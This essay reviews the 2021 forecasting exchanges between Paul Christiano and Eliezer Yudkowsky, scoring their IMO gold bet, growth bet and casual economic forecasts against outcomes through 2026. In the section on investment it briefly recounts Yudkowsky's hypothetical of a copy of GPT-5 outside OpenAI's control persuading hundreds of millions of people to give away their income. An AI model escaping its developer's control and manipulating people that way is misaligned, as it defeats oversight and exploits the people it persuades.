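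Yudkowsky gave no probability for the hardest problem. Christiano thought Yudkowsky might want credit for more than a factor of two if he won on the first forecast, and urged him to name a higher number in advance if so. After posting the terms and emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 16/8 = 2, or one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky. If none did, the ratio would be 92/84, about 1.1, or an eighth of a bit for Christiano. Both men thought the AIs would probably fail, and that result would have been almost no evidence for either side. Either result would have been stronger evidence if Yudkowsky had given a higher probability. At 32%, he would have gained two bits from a win and lost nearly half a bit without one.

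Christiano originally added that observers who gave the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky double weight if Yudkowsky won. A commenter thought this was far too strong, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested an increase closer to 5%. Another reader pointed out that the forecast compared a few hours of Christiano's thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people wanted to know which man's model was right. Christiano replied that neither of them had particularly careful views, and he moved his sentence about double weight to a footnote.

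He was also uneasy about the sides they had taken. He guessed that most people working in deep learning would put the chance even higher than 16%, and he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian position. A win would then have distinguished Yudkowsky from many other forecasters as well as from Christiano.

### What Christiano said a win would show

Christiano wrote down beforehand how he would change his mind, which is rare in these debates. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of hard takeoff, the abrupt kind Yudkowsky expects, from 30% to 50%. He would also give some credit to Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. He believed people understood AI well enough to be surprised by a win, and a win would suggest his error bars had been too narrow.

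A rise from 30% to 50% takes the odds on hard takeoff from 3:7 to 1:1, so Christiano must have thought a win about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for hard takeoff as in one that was not. Since he gave a win 8% overall, he must have given it about 13% in a hard-takeoff world and just under 6% otherwise. His 13% for a world like Yudkowsky's was close to the 16% that Yudkowsky had named. To be consistent, Christiano would have lowered his probability of hard takeoff only from 30% to about 28% after a loss.

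In the same post he wrote that he was mostly testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought a win would be weak evidence about deep facts of intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and about extending trends, because there was almost no trend to extend. It also would not show whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had worked on theorem-proving, or whether investors invest heavily in economically important AI before the end, since theorem-proving was not economically important.

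This list covers most of Christiano's reasons for expecting a gradual takeoff, so a move of 20 percentage points looks large. He explained the move by saying that a win would be evidence that takeoff depends more on social facts and engineering effort than on "a slow march of smooth ML scaling". If a neglected problem is solved as soon as a company tries seriously, other problems might be solved just as suddenly. This reasoning is coherent, but it depends on how the AI wins.

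Christiano said it would be a partial win if an AI got gold in some of the years but could not solve the hardest problems, and his view would then shift in the same direction, but less. A bronze or silver medal would not change his view, and Yudkowsky would get no credit for one unless he had committed to a prediction beforehand. Christiano put the chance of a bronze or silver at perhaps 20%, though he had hardly thought about it.

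### Silver in 2024

The first serious result came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO. They scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved the other three after people had translated them into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. Epoch AI notes that AlphaProof had several days, whereas contestants get four and a half hours for three problems.

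So the result met neither the score nor the time limit, and nobody earned credit under Christiano's terms. It did fit his 2021 view that DeepMind or OpenAI would have a reasonable chance of a bronze if it tried seriously, and that the publicity would attract a larger effort to finish the job. It also resembled Yudkowsky's guess about headlines followed by a gold a year later, with every date moved back by a year. In his newsletter *Import AI 380*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) predicted a gold by the summer of 2026.

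### The argument over wording

Soon after Christiano's post, a reader set up a question on Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts in play money. It would resolve to YES if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One early trader bet the probability down from 58% to 40%, which was still far above both men's forecasts.

By early 2025 the price had reached about 85%, and traders disagreed about what should count as a YES. OpenAI had released new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the trader AdamK argued that the question should resolve to YES if one of these models got a gold score on the 2024 problems without having seen them in training. Eric Neyman replied that developers had to build the AI before the contest, so a new model could count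 only at the 2025 IMO. Another trader feared that Yudkowsky might admit he had lost under the literal terms but claim he was right in spirit.

The confusion went back to November 2021. Yudkowsky had predicted that the technical capability would exist "by end of 2025", because the grand challenge required developers to publish their program and he did not want to predict whether they would. Christiano had also written "end of 2025" before he looked at the past papers. In February he set the terms using the stricter condition that the AI must exist before the contest. Yudkowsky did not correct him or adopt the new wording.

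Christiano told the traders that he would now judge only by the 2025 IMO, and thought Yudkowsky would agree. Shortly before the contest he posted a comment on Manifold explaining how he would decide. He would accept proofs in ordinary or formal language, with no partial credit. The system had at most four and a half hours for each day's problems. The developers had to have the software, computers and settings ready beforehand, and could not run a hundred systems and report whichever did best. The system could produce many candidate proofs as long as it picked one to submit. A company could mark its own AI's work if its conclusion looked defensible. If it made the attempt less than a week after the contest, he would generally trust that nobody had adjusted the system after seeing the problems.

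He admitted that a looser version, in which developers could attempt the 2025 paper until the end of the year, would have been a reasonable reading of what Yudkowsky had said, and he would have given it 10%. It would not be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory based on an attempt late in the year, but the two of them would have been predicting different events.

In the same comment, Christiano reviewed his forecast before he knew the outcome. He attributed his first, more extreme numbers to people's tendency to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field (he had competed at the IMO in 2008). He did not regard this as a mistake about AI, because he had corrected most of it within a week, before any new AI result. He thought the bias and a wish to be consistent had probably still kept his final figure too low, but that the larger reason was that public progress in AI mathematics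 since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

By then the price had fallen to about 45%. Nobody had announced a result better than silver, and ordinary language models had done badly on proofs in the American olympiad that spring.

### Gold in July 2025

The contest took place in Australia on 15 and 16 July 2025. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems, scoring 35 of 42 points, the threshold for gold. The announcement, which *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) reprints, says that the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI chose three former IMO medallists as graders, who marked each proof independently and had to agree on the score.

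On Monday, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of its Gemini model had earned the same score on the same five problems. IMO graders had marked these proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the gold-medal score and called the solutions clear and precise. Google had trained the model further on mathematical proofs and given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about the IMO. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, called the two results equally impressive. A year earlier, as Willison notes, DeepMind's systems had needed people to translate the problems and had taken up to three days on some. This time a single model worked from the official text and finished within the time limit.

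The mathematician Terence Tao, a past IMO gold medallist, warned against comparing such results with each other or with the students' scores. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes remarks in which he imagined a team leader who changes the contest for his students. The leader might give them several days for each problem, rewrite the questions, let them work together, hand in only the best of six answers, or quietly withdraw the team if it does badly. Students who would struggle to win bronze under the normal rules might then reliably get gold. Tao said he would not comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest.

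His warning matters less for this forecast than for a ranking of AI systems. Christiano had ruled out extra days and helpful rewriting, and had explicitly allowed an AI to try many approaches at once and choose among them. It would not matter either if some teams silently withdrew, because the question was whether *any* AI could do it, and Christiano had said that a hundred companies could each make an attempt. Readers who distrusted OpenAI's marking could rely on Google's result, which the IMO's own graders had marked.

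The probability on Manifold went to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. A reader who reported this under Christiano's post thought the result did not yet meet the bet's standards but looked close to a win for Yudkowsky. The question then resolved to YES, and another commenter there wrote that Christiano had confirmed it, so Yudkowsky gained his one bit.

### The hardest problem

Christiano's second forecast, the 4%, came out the other way. Applying his rule to each paper gives the following:

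| Year | Hardest problem under the rule | Reason | Did an AI solve it under the conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Problem 6 | Problem 6 was combinatorics | No |
| 2023 | Problem 3 | Problem 6 was geometry | No |
| 2024 | Problem 3 | Problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra | No |
| 2025 | Problem 6 | Problem 6 was combinatorics | No |

The substitution made a difference in 2024. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no contestant managed, but not problem 3. According to Epoch AI, problem 6 asks for a proof that any function with one given property also has another. A person would build up general facts about such functions, but AlphaProof applied the given property repeatedly until it had a long, tedious case-by-case proof. Epoch AI found no way to solve problem 3 like this. Christiano had written the rule because he expected some algebra to be hard for people and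 easier for machines, as problem 6 was. Without the substitution, an AI would have solved the "hardest" problem in 2024, although it would still have exceeded the time limit.

In 2025, problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so there was no substitution, and both companies' models failed on problem 6. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) cites difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who put only problem 6 and two other IMO problems since 2000 in his top category, "brutal". No language model even found the right answer, which contestants needed before they could start a proof. An OpenAI researcher said that the company's model at least knew that it had no correct solution.

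The models' failure on problem 6 fits Christiano's intuition about hard, unusual combinatorics, but it cannot count as a win over Yudkowsky, who never gave a probability for it. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained only a likelihood ratio of 96/92, or about a sixteenth of a bit. In November 2021 Christiano had also suggested a side bet, which Yudkowsky did not take up, on whether a winning AI would solve all six problems. Christiano gave this 20% and thought Yudkowsky might say 50%. If Yudkowsky had agreed to 50%, the failure would have favoured Christiano by a ratio of 80/50, or about two thirds of a bit, and cancelled most of his loss on the gold medal.

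The models also won gold in a different way from the one Christiano had thought most likely. He had mainly worried about a more traditional theorem-proving program in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough for gold. Such a program could have solved the geometry and inequality problems and the two easiest problems. The 2025 threshold was 35, and general language models reached it with proofs in ordinary prose. Less than four years earlier, his median guess had been that in five years AI would solve 10% of the shortlisted problems outside geometry and simple inequalities. The models solved four of the five IMO problems outside geometry, though the six IMO problems are not a random sample of the shortlist.

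### How surprising the result was

Some of the people best placed to foresee the result did not expect it. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's work on the IMO, recalled that in 2021 his doctoral adviser asked him to forecast AI's score in July 2025 on MATH, a set of school competition problems. He predicted 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's interview with the team, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he says that in his first week at the company he thought an IMO gold in 2025 was really unlikely.

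Just before the contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google reported a result for it. It gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, which would mean bronze or silver, but only a 5% chance that one would either solve problem 3 or 6 or find a creative solution. Two language models then solved problem 3.

But problem 3 turned out to be unusually easy. In its review after the contest, Epoch AI argues that the gold medals revealed little about AI's abilities. The IMO normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 it had five easy or medium problems and the "brutal" one, and only one other IMO since 2000 had five problems rated so low. Google had already announced in May that its model could solve a harder problem than any of the five. Publicly available models also did fairly well on them, and the best could solve problem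 3 given several attempts. Epoch AI thought the new result was mainly the reliability of the two gold-level models, which each submitted one answer per problem and made no logical errors in five proofs.

This weakens the gold as a measure of AI's progress, but Yudkowsky still keeps his bit, because both forecasts already allowed for a favourable year. They covered medals in any of four contests, and Christiano had raised his probability because one of the exam papers might suit machines.

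TheBayesian (2025), in *TheBayesian's Shortform*, writes that a Google gold was unsurprising on such an easy exam, since the previous year's specialised systems might have managed it, but that a gold for a general language model of the kind OpenAI described was surprising. Mowshowitz grew more alarmed as he looked at the details, because both companies presented their methods as more general than those of 2024. A commenter under *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* said that the headline result "was obviously going to happen". Another replied that this could hardly be true when Manifold traders had given it about a 40% chance just beforehand.

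Christiano's announced updates are harder to check than the score. The outcome matches his description of a partial win, with gold in some years and no solution to the hardest problem, so by his own plan he should have ended between 30% and 50% on hard takeoff, though he had not said where in that range. Neither he nor Yudkowsky posted a new probability under the original terms. After the question resolved, one reader there said they had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

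The way the models won gold gave Christiano a reason to change his views less than he had planned. He had expected a win to show what engineering effort can do on a neglected problem, in contrast to the steady scaling of machine learning. By OpenAI's account, its model was not built for the IMO. Wei presented it as the next step in a series of mathematics tests that take the best people about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes per problem, and credited general training methods and more computing power when answering. If this is accurate, the gold came from the most heavily funded part of AI research, where Christiano expected progress to be fairly smooth. But that progress had also been faster than he thought likely. Before either company announced its score, he had conceded that he put it near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

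## Economic forecasts, with and without a wager

The Olympiad forecast concerned a small area of AI research with little commercial value. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed much more about the economy. They twice discussed a bet on world economic growth but never agreed on its terms. In the same conversations, they made casual forecasts about coding tools, chips, investment and chatbots, and most of these can now be compared with what happened.

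### The growth bet

Christiano first suggested betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before the end of the world. The two men later discussed the four-year doubling from Christiano's essay, which requires growth of about 19% a year. Both rates are far above recent growth. Christiano looked up the figures during the chat and found growth of 3–4% a year since 2010, after a high of 5.5% in 2006–2007.

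Christiano thought a year of 10% economic growth was very likely, though it might come too late to be very useful as evidence. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky called such a year "genuinely hard" and named only one way it could happen: somebody would have to get GPT-4 well before any political opponents did, then use it to fill Twitter with persuasive support for building houses. Earlier that day he had sketched a larger version of this story, in which AI persuades a few developed countries to open their borders and permit construction, world output doubles in four years, and then a more advanced AI kills everyone anyway. He could therefore have lost even the bet on a four-year doubling without changing his mind about the danger.

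He also wanted to exclude a year that looked good only because the year before was bad. This mattered in 2021 because, by the International Monetary Fund's figures, world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and rose by about 6% in 2021, an average of less than 2% a year. Yudkowsky said that if growth reached 10% because people were using AI everywhere, he would happily agree that this sounded like Christiano's view coming true, although his own model was also consistent with it.

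Six days later he described a 10% rise that he said would feel much more like part of a FOOM, his side's word for an abrupt takeoff. In this case, the production of computing power starts at 2.5% of world output and quadruples, which adds 7.5 percentage points by itself. The two men would therefore have needed to agree on the cause of the growth as well as its size.

A bet on the four-year doubling could have been far more informative than the Olympiad forecast. Christiano gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten, so he presumably gave the four-year doubling about two in three. Yudkowsky never gave a number, but he considered it "massively overdetermined" that no such doubling would come first. Suppose he had said 5%. If the doubling came first, the likelihood ratio would be 67/5, about 13 to one in Christiano's favour, or nearly four bits of evidence.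 If the world ended or output doubled in a single year first, the ratio would be 95/33, nearly three to one in Yudkowsky's favour.

Yudkowsky could win only when the world was about to end, a problem Christiano tried to fix in February 2022 in the thread under his Olympiad terms. He discussed a milder test, growth of 10% a year for four years, with a deadline of 2045. (Four such years would raise output by 46%, less than half of what a doubling requires.) Yudkowsky would win as soon as the end looked too close for four years of fast growth to happen first. Christiano suggested a year of 50% growth after a year of less than 10% as an example of such a moment.

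If world output grew by 4% in 2034 and 50% in 2035, Yudkowsky would win at the end of 2035, while people were still alive to give him credit. If growth was instead 12%, 15%, 20% and 30% in four successive years, Christiano would win.

Yudkowsky's main scenario has no year of 50% growth before the world ends, so the early payment would never come due. Christiano therefore offered a looser condition: Yudkowsky would also win if it became clear enough that AI research was accelerating too fast for the economy to keep up. Someone would have to judge this shortly before the world ended, and Yudkowsky doubted that people would be able to notice.

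Another problem with the 2045 deadline was that Yudkowsky could win because AI was late, regardless of how abruptly it arrived. In the same post, Christiano gave only a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, so he probably expected the deadline to pass without four years of fast growth. He said he would give the growth a higher probability without the deadline, but that this would make it even harder for Yudkowsky to win. A higher growth threshold would lower Christiano's probability, and he guessed that they would learn more by disagreeing about likelier events.

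He called the arrangement "kind of unsatisfying" because it paid out just before the end and on fairly arbitrary conditions. He was open to a better one, but they did not find one.

If Christiano and Yudkowsky had cared only about money, they could have solved the problem by having Christiano pay Yudkowsky in 2022 and collect a larger sum if fast growth came. Yudkowsky already had a bet like this with the economist Bryan Caplan, who gave him $100 at the start and is owed $200 if the world survives to 2030. But Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted to find out whose forecasts deserved more trust, and they could not learn that from an advance payment.

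### Three events that Yudkowsky associated with Christiano's view

In the February thread, Yudkowsky recalled that they had settled on the Olympiad only after he had named several events that looked more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. He listed three of them:

- average programmers, of about the level of a man he named, earning $10 million a year
- the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the world ends
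- somebody spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model

Christiano expected only the doubling. He didn't know what kind of programmer Yudkowsky had in mind, but he didn't think many would ever earn $10 million. He also didn't expect anyone to spend $10 trillion on one model until people had faced the danger of misaligned AI. He assumed Yudkowsky agreed that society would eventually spend far more than that, so it was unclear whether they disagreed at all.

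None of the three events has happened. World output has grown by a little over 3% a year since 2022. Technology companies have reportedly offered a few star AI researchers far more than $10 million, but the forecast was about average programmers. The absence of these events is hardly evidence for either man's view, because neither expected them so early.

Christiano proposed softer versions that they could check sooner. For example, he assumed that he thought a $1 billion training run was much more likely than Yudkowsky did. He thought evidence usually weakens a worldview modestly and seldom falsifies it, so a smaller event was still worth betting on. Yudkowsky did not give a probability. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about $1 billion, so the two men could have scored this bet within a few years.

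### The forecasts nobody bet on

In the comments under their first log, Yudkowsky wrote that he and Christiano were still only describing how they pictured the future and did not have a decent portfolio of bets. He added that someone who came back in five years (November 2026) could at least try to work out who had sounded right.

| Forecast in 2021 | Who made it, and how firmly | Other side's response | Position in October 2026 |
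|---|---|---|---|
| Income from coding assistants starts below $10 million a year and then doubles yearly | Christiano, as a rough guess | Yudkowsky would not be very surprised by stagnation or by a leap | Failed. The forecast implies at most about $160 million, and one product has passed $2.5 billion |
| Nvidia loses its price premium | Christiano, fairly firmly, with no date | Yudkowsky had no counter-forecast | Failed so far. Its profit margin has risen |
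| AI investment reaches trillions of dollars | Christiano, as a guess, with no date | Yudkowsky called the scenario "pretty darn prohibited" | Open. Four companies plan about $725 billion of capital spending this year, but this is not research spending |
| AI automates AI research gradually, before the end | Christiano, firmly | Yudkowsky tentatively placed *full* automation after the end | Partly true by the laboratories' own accounts |
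| Companion chatbots earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars can go anywhere | Yudkowsky, as an impression | Christiano asked for a clearer definition | Open |
| The value of machine translation grows about twofold a year, not tenfold | Christiano, with about 60% confidence in a related claim | Yudkowsky allowed for large jumps in use | Impossible to score without an agreed measure |

The figures behind the table differ in quality. Nvidia's annual accounts are audited. Companies commit publicly to capital spending plans but can revise them. Most figures for AI income are unaudited and "annualised", which usually means a company has multiplied its latest month's income by twelve.

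### Coding tools and translation

Christiano's forecast for coding tools was the clearest miss. He had OpenAI's Codex in mind and expected its value to be modest compared with the cost of the research. If income began at $10 million in 2022, four doublings would bring it to $160 million in 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic put the annualised income of Claude Code, its coding assistant, at more than $2.5 billion. That one product's income is about sixteen times the forecast. The figure is Anthropic's own, but even a tenth of it would exceed the forecast.

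The forecast may have predicted the shape of the growth correctly but not its rate. Growth from $10 million to $2.5 billion is a factor of 250, or about eight doublings, which is one every six months if spread evenly over four years. But individual products grew much more suddenly. Anthropic says Claude Code reached $1 billion a year in revenue within six months of its general release in May 2025. Whether this is the "jumpier" growth that Yudkowsky had wanted to bet on depends on whether one counts a product or the whole industry.

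Yudkowsky did not predict this growth either. He said he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively in two and programmers adopted it everywhere. If both men had given probabilities for income in 2026, a forecast this broad would probably have beaten Christiano's because it would have assigned more probability to a very high figure. It would also have assigned some to a very low figure, which would have limited Yudkowsky's advantage.

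Christiano claimed more generally in the comments that almost all AI profits would come from areas that had made almost as much profit in recent years. Coding assistants look like an exception, since they earned very little in 2021. But his claim was about profit, not income, and he did not say how many years he meant or how much counted as "almost as much".

Christiano was more precise about machine translation. He guessed that it was worth about $100 million a year in 2021 and that its value would grow each year by a factor closer to two than to ten. He proposed measuring how sudden the growth was by counting the doublings in each year. If the value went from $100 million to $200 million, then to $400 million, then to $1.6 billion, it would have doubled four times in three years, twice in the final year. He was about 60% confident that most of the doublings would come in years when the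 value less than tripled.

Yudkowsky replied that his model allowed large jumps in how many people use machine translation, but that he was less sure anyone could charge much for it. He asked whether Christiano expected the number of users to grow gradually too. Christiano said the value would grow gradually, but that counts of users or words depend too much on how one defines them.

If its value doubled every year, machine translation would be worth $3.2 billion in 2026. It is hard to tell whether it is worth that much, because many people now translate with general chatbots and pay one subscription for everything the chatbot does. Christiano and Yudkowsky would have needed to agree in 2021 on how much of such a subscription to count as spending on translation.

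Even a clear jump might not have been strong evidence about takeoff. In his commentary on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky granted that somebody might make a lot of money selling a superhuman translator for six months before the world ended, but he did not think this would double world output or save anyone.

### Nvidia's premium

Christiano thought Nvidia was selling its graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, at about ten times what they cost to make. He attributed this markup to a technical lead that competitors had not bothered to challenge, because until recently Nvidia had sold few chips for anything but games. Google's own AI chip, the TPU, had caught up quickly. He therefore expected customers to move away from Nvidia eventually and its markup to shrink, making computing power cheaper.

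He had already put money on a version of this forecast. Over the previous year he had moved his Nvidia investment into other semiconductor companies, which rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. He said losing that bet only made him like it more for the next year. He also admitted he had wrongly expected Google to compete harder for this market.

Yudkowsky asked Christiano which companies he was comparing with Nvidia, and Christiano offered TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Yudkowsky warned that a comparison of two shares is noisy, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could decide the result. Christiano agreed, and added that TSMC did not depend much on AI anyway. Yudkowsky also asked what period the forecast about the markup covered, since one year sounded very fast, but Christiano did not give a date.

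The result depends heavily on the length of the period. Over the following year, Nvidia's shares fell by about 40% and TSMC's by about a third, so Christiano would narrowly have won. But by the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares were at about eight times their price on the night of the chat, and TSMC's were at about two and a half times.

The markup has grown too. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from about 65% in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to 75% three years later. This means that Nvidia went from selling its products for about 2.9 times what they cost to make to selling them for four times. These figures cover everything Nvidia sells, so they do not test Christiano's estimate of a tenfold markup on AI chips, but they moved in the opposite direction from his forecast.

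Demand has not moved away from Nvidia either. Its quarterly revenue doubled to $96 billion, of which data centres accounted for $89 billion (Fortune, August 2026, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*). Google has found large customers for its chips, including Anthropic, so the eventual move that Christiano predicted could still happen. His forecast gave no date, so we can say only that it has not come true so far.

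### Trillions of dollars

In 2021, Christiano estimated that the world spent about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $10 billion on AI research. He guessed that the total would reach trillions before the end. Yudkowsky asked whether investors would spend this in hope of future profit or because AI was already earning trillions. Christiano said it would mostly be in hope of future profit, but that income would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky called this whole scenario "pretty darn prohibited".

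Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, reports that the four companies plan $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, for a two-year total of more than $1.1 trillion. This spending cannot be compared directly with the research budgets that Christiano started from, because it buys data centres, chips and power equipment, much of it to serve customers, and some of it would have happened without AI.

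AI companies' revenue is also well short of trillions. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) cites unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) cites a single unnamed source. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined annualized revenue is about $135 billion.

The scenario Yudkowsky ruled out has not happened, but his account of how investment could rise looks weaker. He thought it would grow quickly mainly if AI became hugely profitable in a way that regulators could not stop, as Bitcoin had. He imagined a copy of GPT-5 outside OpenAI's control persuading hundreds of millions of people to give away much of their income, though he stressed that he did not mainly expect this. Investment has instead grown through ordinary companies building data centres, largely in the hope of future profit,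 much as Christiano described.

Yudkowsky had also asked why the figure needed to be trillions. He thought that if many companies were investing hundreds of billions, it would already be hard for one of them to get far ahead. Christiano agreed that it would be hard but thought it could still happen. Capital spending has now reached that level.

The four companies plan to invest $725 billion this year, about 0.6% of world output. In the September conversation with Cotra, Christiano said that making and researching hardware and software would probably account for 10–20% of world output by the time AI takes over its own improvement. A $10 trillion training run, the event on Yudkowsky's list, would cost nearly fourteen times as much as the four companies' planned investment.

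### AI that does AI research

The laboratories now publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but they produce the figures themselves. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

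AI wrote most of the code before it led much of the research, which fits Christiano's forecast of gradual automation. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is less clearly gradual, though part of its speed may come from the measure. If Claude improves steadily until it can just manage to lead a common type of project, many projects can start to count as led by Claude at about the same time.

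Outside evidence is more modest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

Christiano's milestone was AI that doubles the productivity of the whole research field, and none of these figures measures that. Yudkowsky tentatively claimed that AI will do *all* of the research only after the end. This has not been refuted, because people still supervise the work and choose its direction.

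### Companion chatbots and self-driving cars

Yudkowsky's clearest commercial forecast was about chatbots that act as romantic companions. In November 2021 he wrote that his "sheer impression" was that they would earn $1 billion a year before AI was free to drive on public roads. He hadn't looked into either business, and would not have been surprised if companion chatbots already earned that much in China. He had picked this industry partly because it was relatively unregulated, so a better product could quickly make more money.

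Christiano was happy to disagree about chatbots but wanted far more precision than "wouldn't be surprised". He expected the technology to change first and social habits to follow, which would affect how quickly people adopted it. He also did not know what "freedom of the road" meant. He suggested asking when a driverless taxi service such as Waymo One, or self-driving trucks, would reach a specified yearly income.

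Yudkowsky saw a problem with using income as a test. In September he had said that a car able to handle 99% of road situations was economically almost worthless, but that it would work in a new city built around such cars. In November he worried that existing technology might earn $10 billion a year in some restricted, lightly regulated use, which would satisfy a bet about income even if no car could drive everywhere.

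Waymo has since built a business of this restricted kind. In early 2026 it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. At an assumed $20 a ride, that would bring in about $420 million a year. Waymo was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, which would bring in just over $1 billion a year at the same price.

Companion chatbots had not clearly reached $1 billion either. Appfigures, a firm that estimates app sales, expected companion apps to earn about $120 million worldwide in 2025. That estimate leaves out websites and people who use a general chatbot as a companion, so the true figure could be much higher. Governments have also begun to regulate the industry. *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (South China Morning Post, July 2026) describes how two large Chinese companies prepared for new rules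 on humanlike chatbots.

Whether Yudkowsky's forecast proves correct could therefore depend on whose definition is used. If Waymo meets its target before companion chatbots earn $1 billion, he would lose under Christiano's test of taxi income. He could still win under his own wording, because Waymo's cars work only in the areas it has chosen to serve.

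## Later demands, 2022–2023

In the spring of 2022, soon after the last transcript appeared, Yudkowsky began to write publicly that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Many readers could not assess the technical arguments and had to decide how far to trust him. Some asked how his earlier predictions had turned out, and people in the debate proved to mean very different things by "track record".

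### What counts as a track record

Jotto999, the commenter who had refused to count the predictions of Hassabis and Amodei as a record, expanded his objection in May 2022 in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. He compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble, says that nobody can time a recession, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argued that forecasters have a record only if they publish their forecasts beforehand, word them so that people will agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck and selection. He originally wrote that Yudkowsky had "claimed" a great forecasting record, but changed the word to "implied" after a reader objected that Yudkowsky had never said this.

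Yudkowsky's mockery of the forecasters on Metaculus directly prompted the post. On 18 April, after they had shortened their timeline to a weak form of AGI by about five years, he complained on Twitter of watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions". The principle is sound, because someone who gives an event a 40% chance today and is sure to give it 60% next month should give it 60% now. If anyone could tell that the Metaculus date would keep moving earlier, the forecasters should already have moved it. Jotto999 answered that Yudkowsky could have entered his own dates on the site, where people could compare them with everyone else's.

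By 12 May the date had moved by about as much again, after DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could play video games and hold a conversation. Yudkowsky replied to Jotto999 that his own April post had asked what Metaculus would be forecasting in three years. He said the question implied the date would move again, and claimed it as "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one".

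A commenter thought that nearly anyone on Metaculus would have predicted the same. The commenter gave an 80% chance that the date for general AI would move five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move five years later at some point. Both moves happened. The median was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and March 2038 later. Even if Yudkowsky had been certain of a move to an earlier date, the ratio of his probability to the commenter's would be 100/80, or about a third of a bit in his favour. Over a longer period the date did move earlier, as he said it would. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave October 2032 for the first general AI system.

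The jump in May also had a more mundane explanation. One forecaster said he had doubted that anybody would bother to build a single system for both language tasks and games, which the question required. After Gato removed that doubt, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. He had learned something about what laboratories wanted to build, but not necessarily that AGI was closer.

Yudkowsky had also claimed to have done better than Hanson in their 2008 debate, and the comments show how hard that is to judge. One reader recalled that Hanson had expected AI to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing, which language models have clearly refuted. Christiano agreed that Hanson looked bad on some points but thought Yudkowsky did on others. Yudkowsky had imagined a small group taking over the world with an AI, but by 2022 the leading projects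 cost billions of dollars and were still growing. Another reader replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2. Christiano answered that far fewer than ten of them had worked on it, and that GPT-2 was very far from taking over the world. He eventually called the discussion unproductive and said it mostly reinforced Jotto999's point that people should predict something.

Yudkowsky had said that he did not publish dates because naming particular years was "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and he feared that his stated probabilities would be stupider than his intuitions. He acknowledged, however, that his behaviour suggested a median well before 2050. Jotto999 replied that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and asked how Yudkowsky could know whether his intuitions were any good without testing them. He also rejected the claim that short-term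 questions reveal nothing about long-term judgment. He argued that people who forecast well over three years may still do no better than chance over thirty, but that those who forecast badly over three years deserve even less trust.

Bensinger, who had edited the transcripts, thought Jotto999 was attacking a claim that Yudkowsky had not made. Yudkowsky had said that one Metaculus estimate was wrong, and a physicist can reasonably say this about a question involving physics without expecting to beat the site on everything else. Bensinger conceded that Yudkowsky should not get much public credit for saying so, because he had not clearly stated beforehand that the estimate was too late or by how much.

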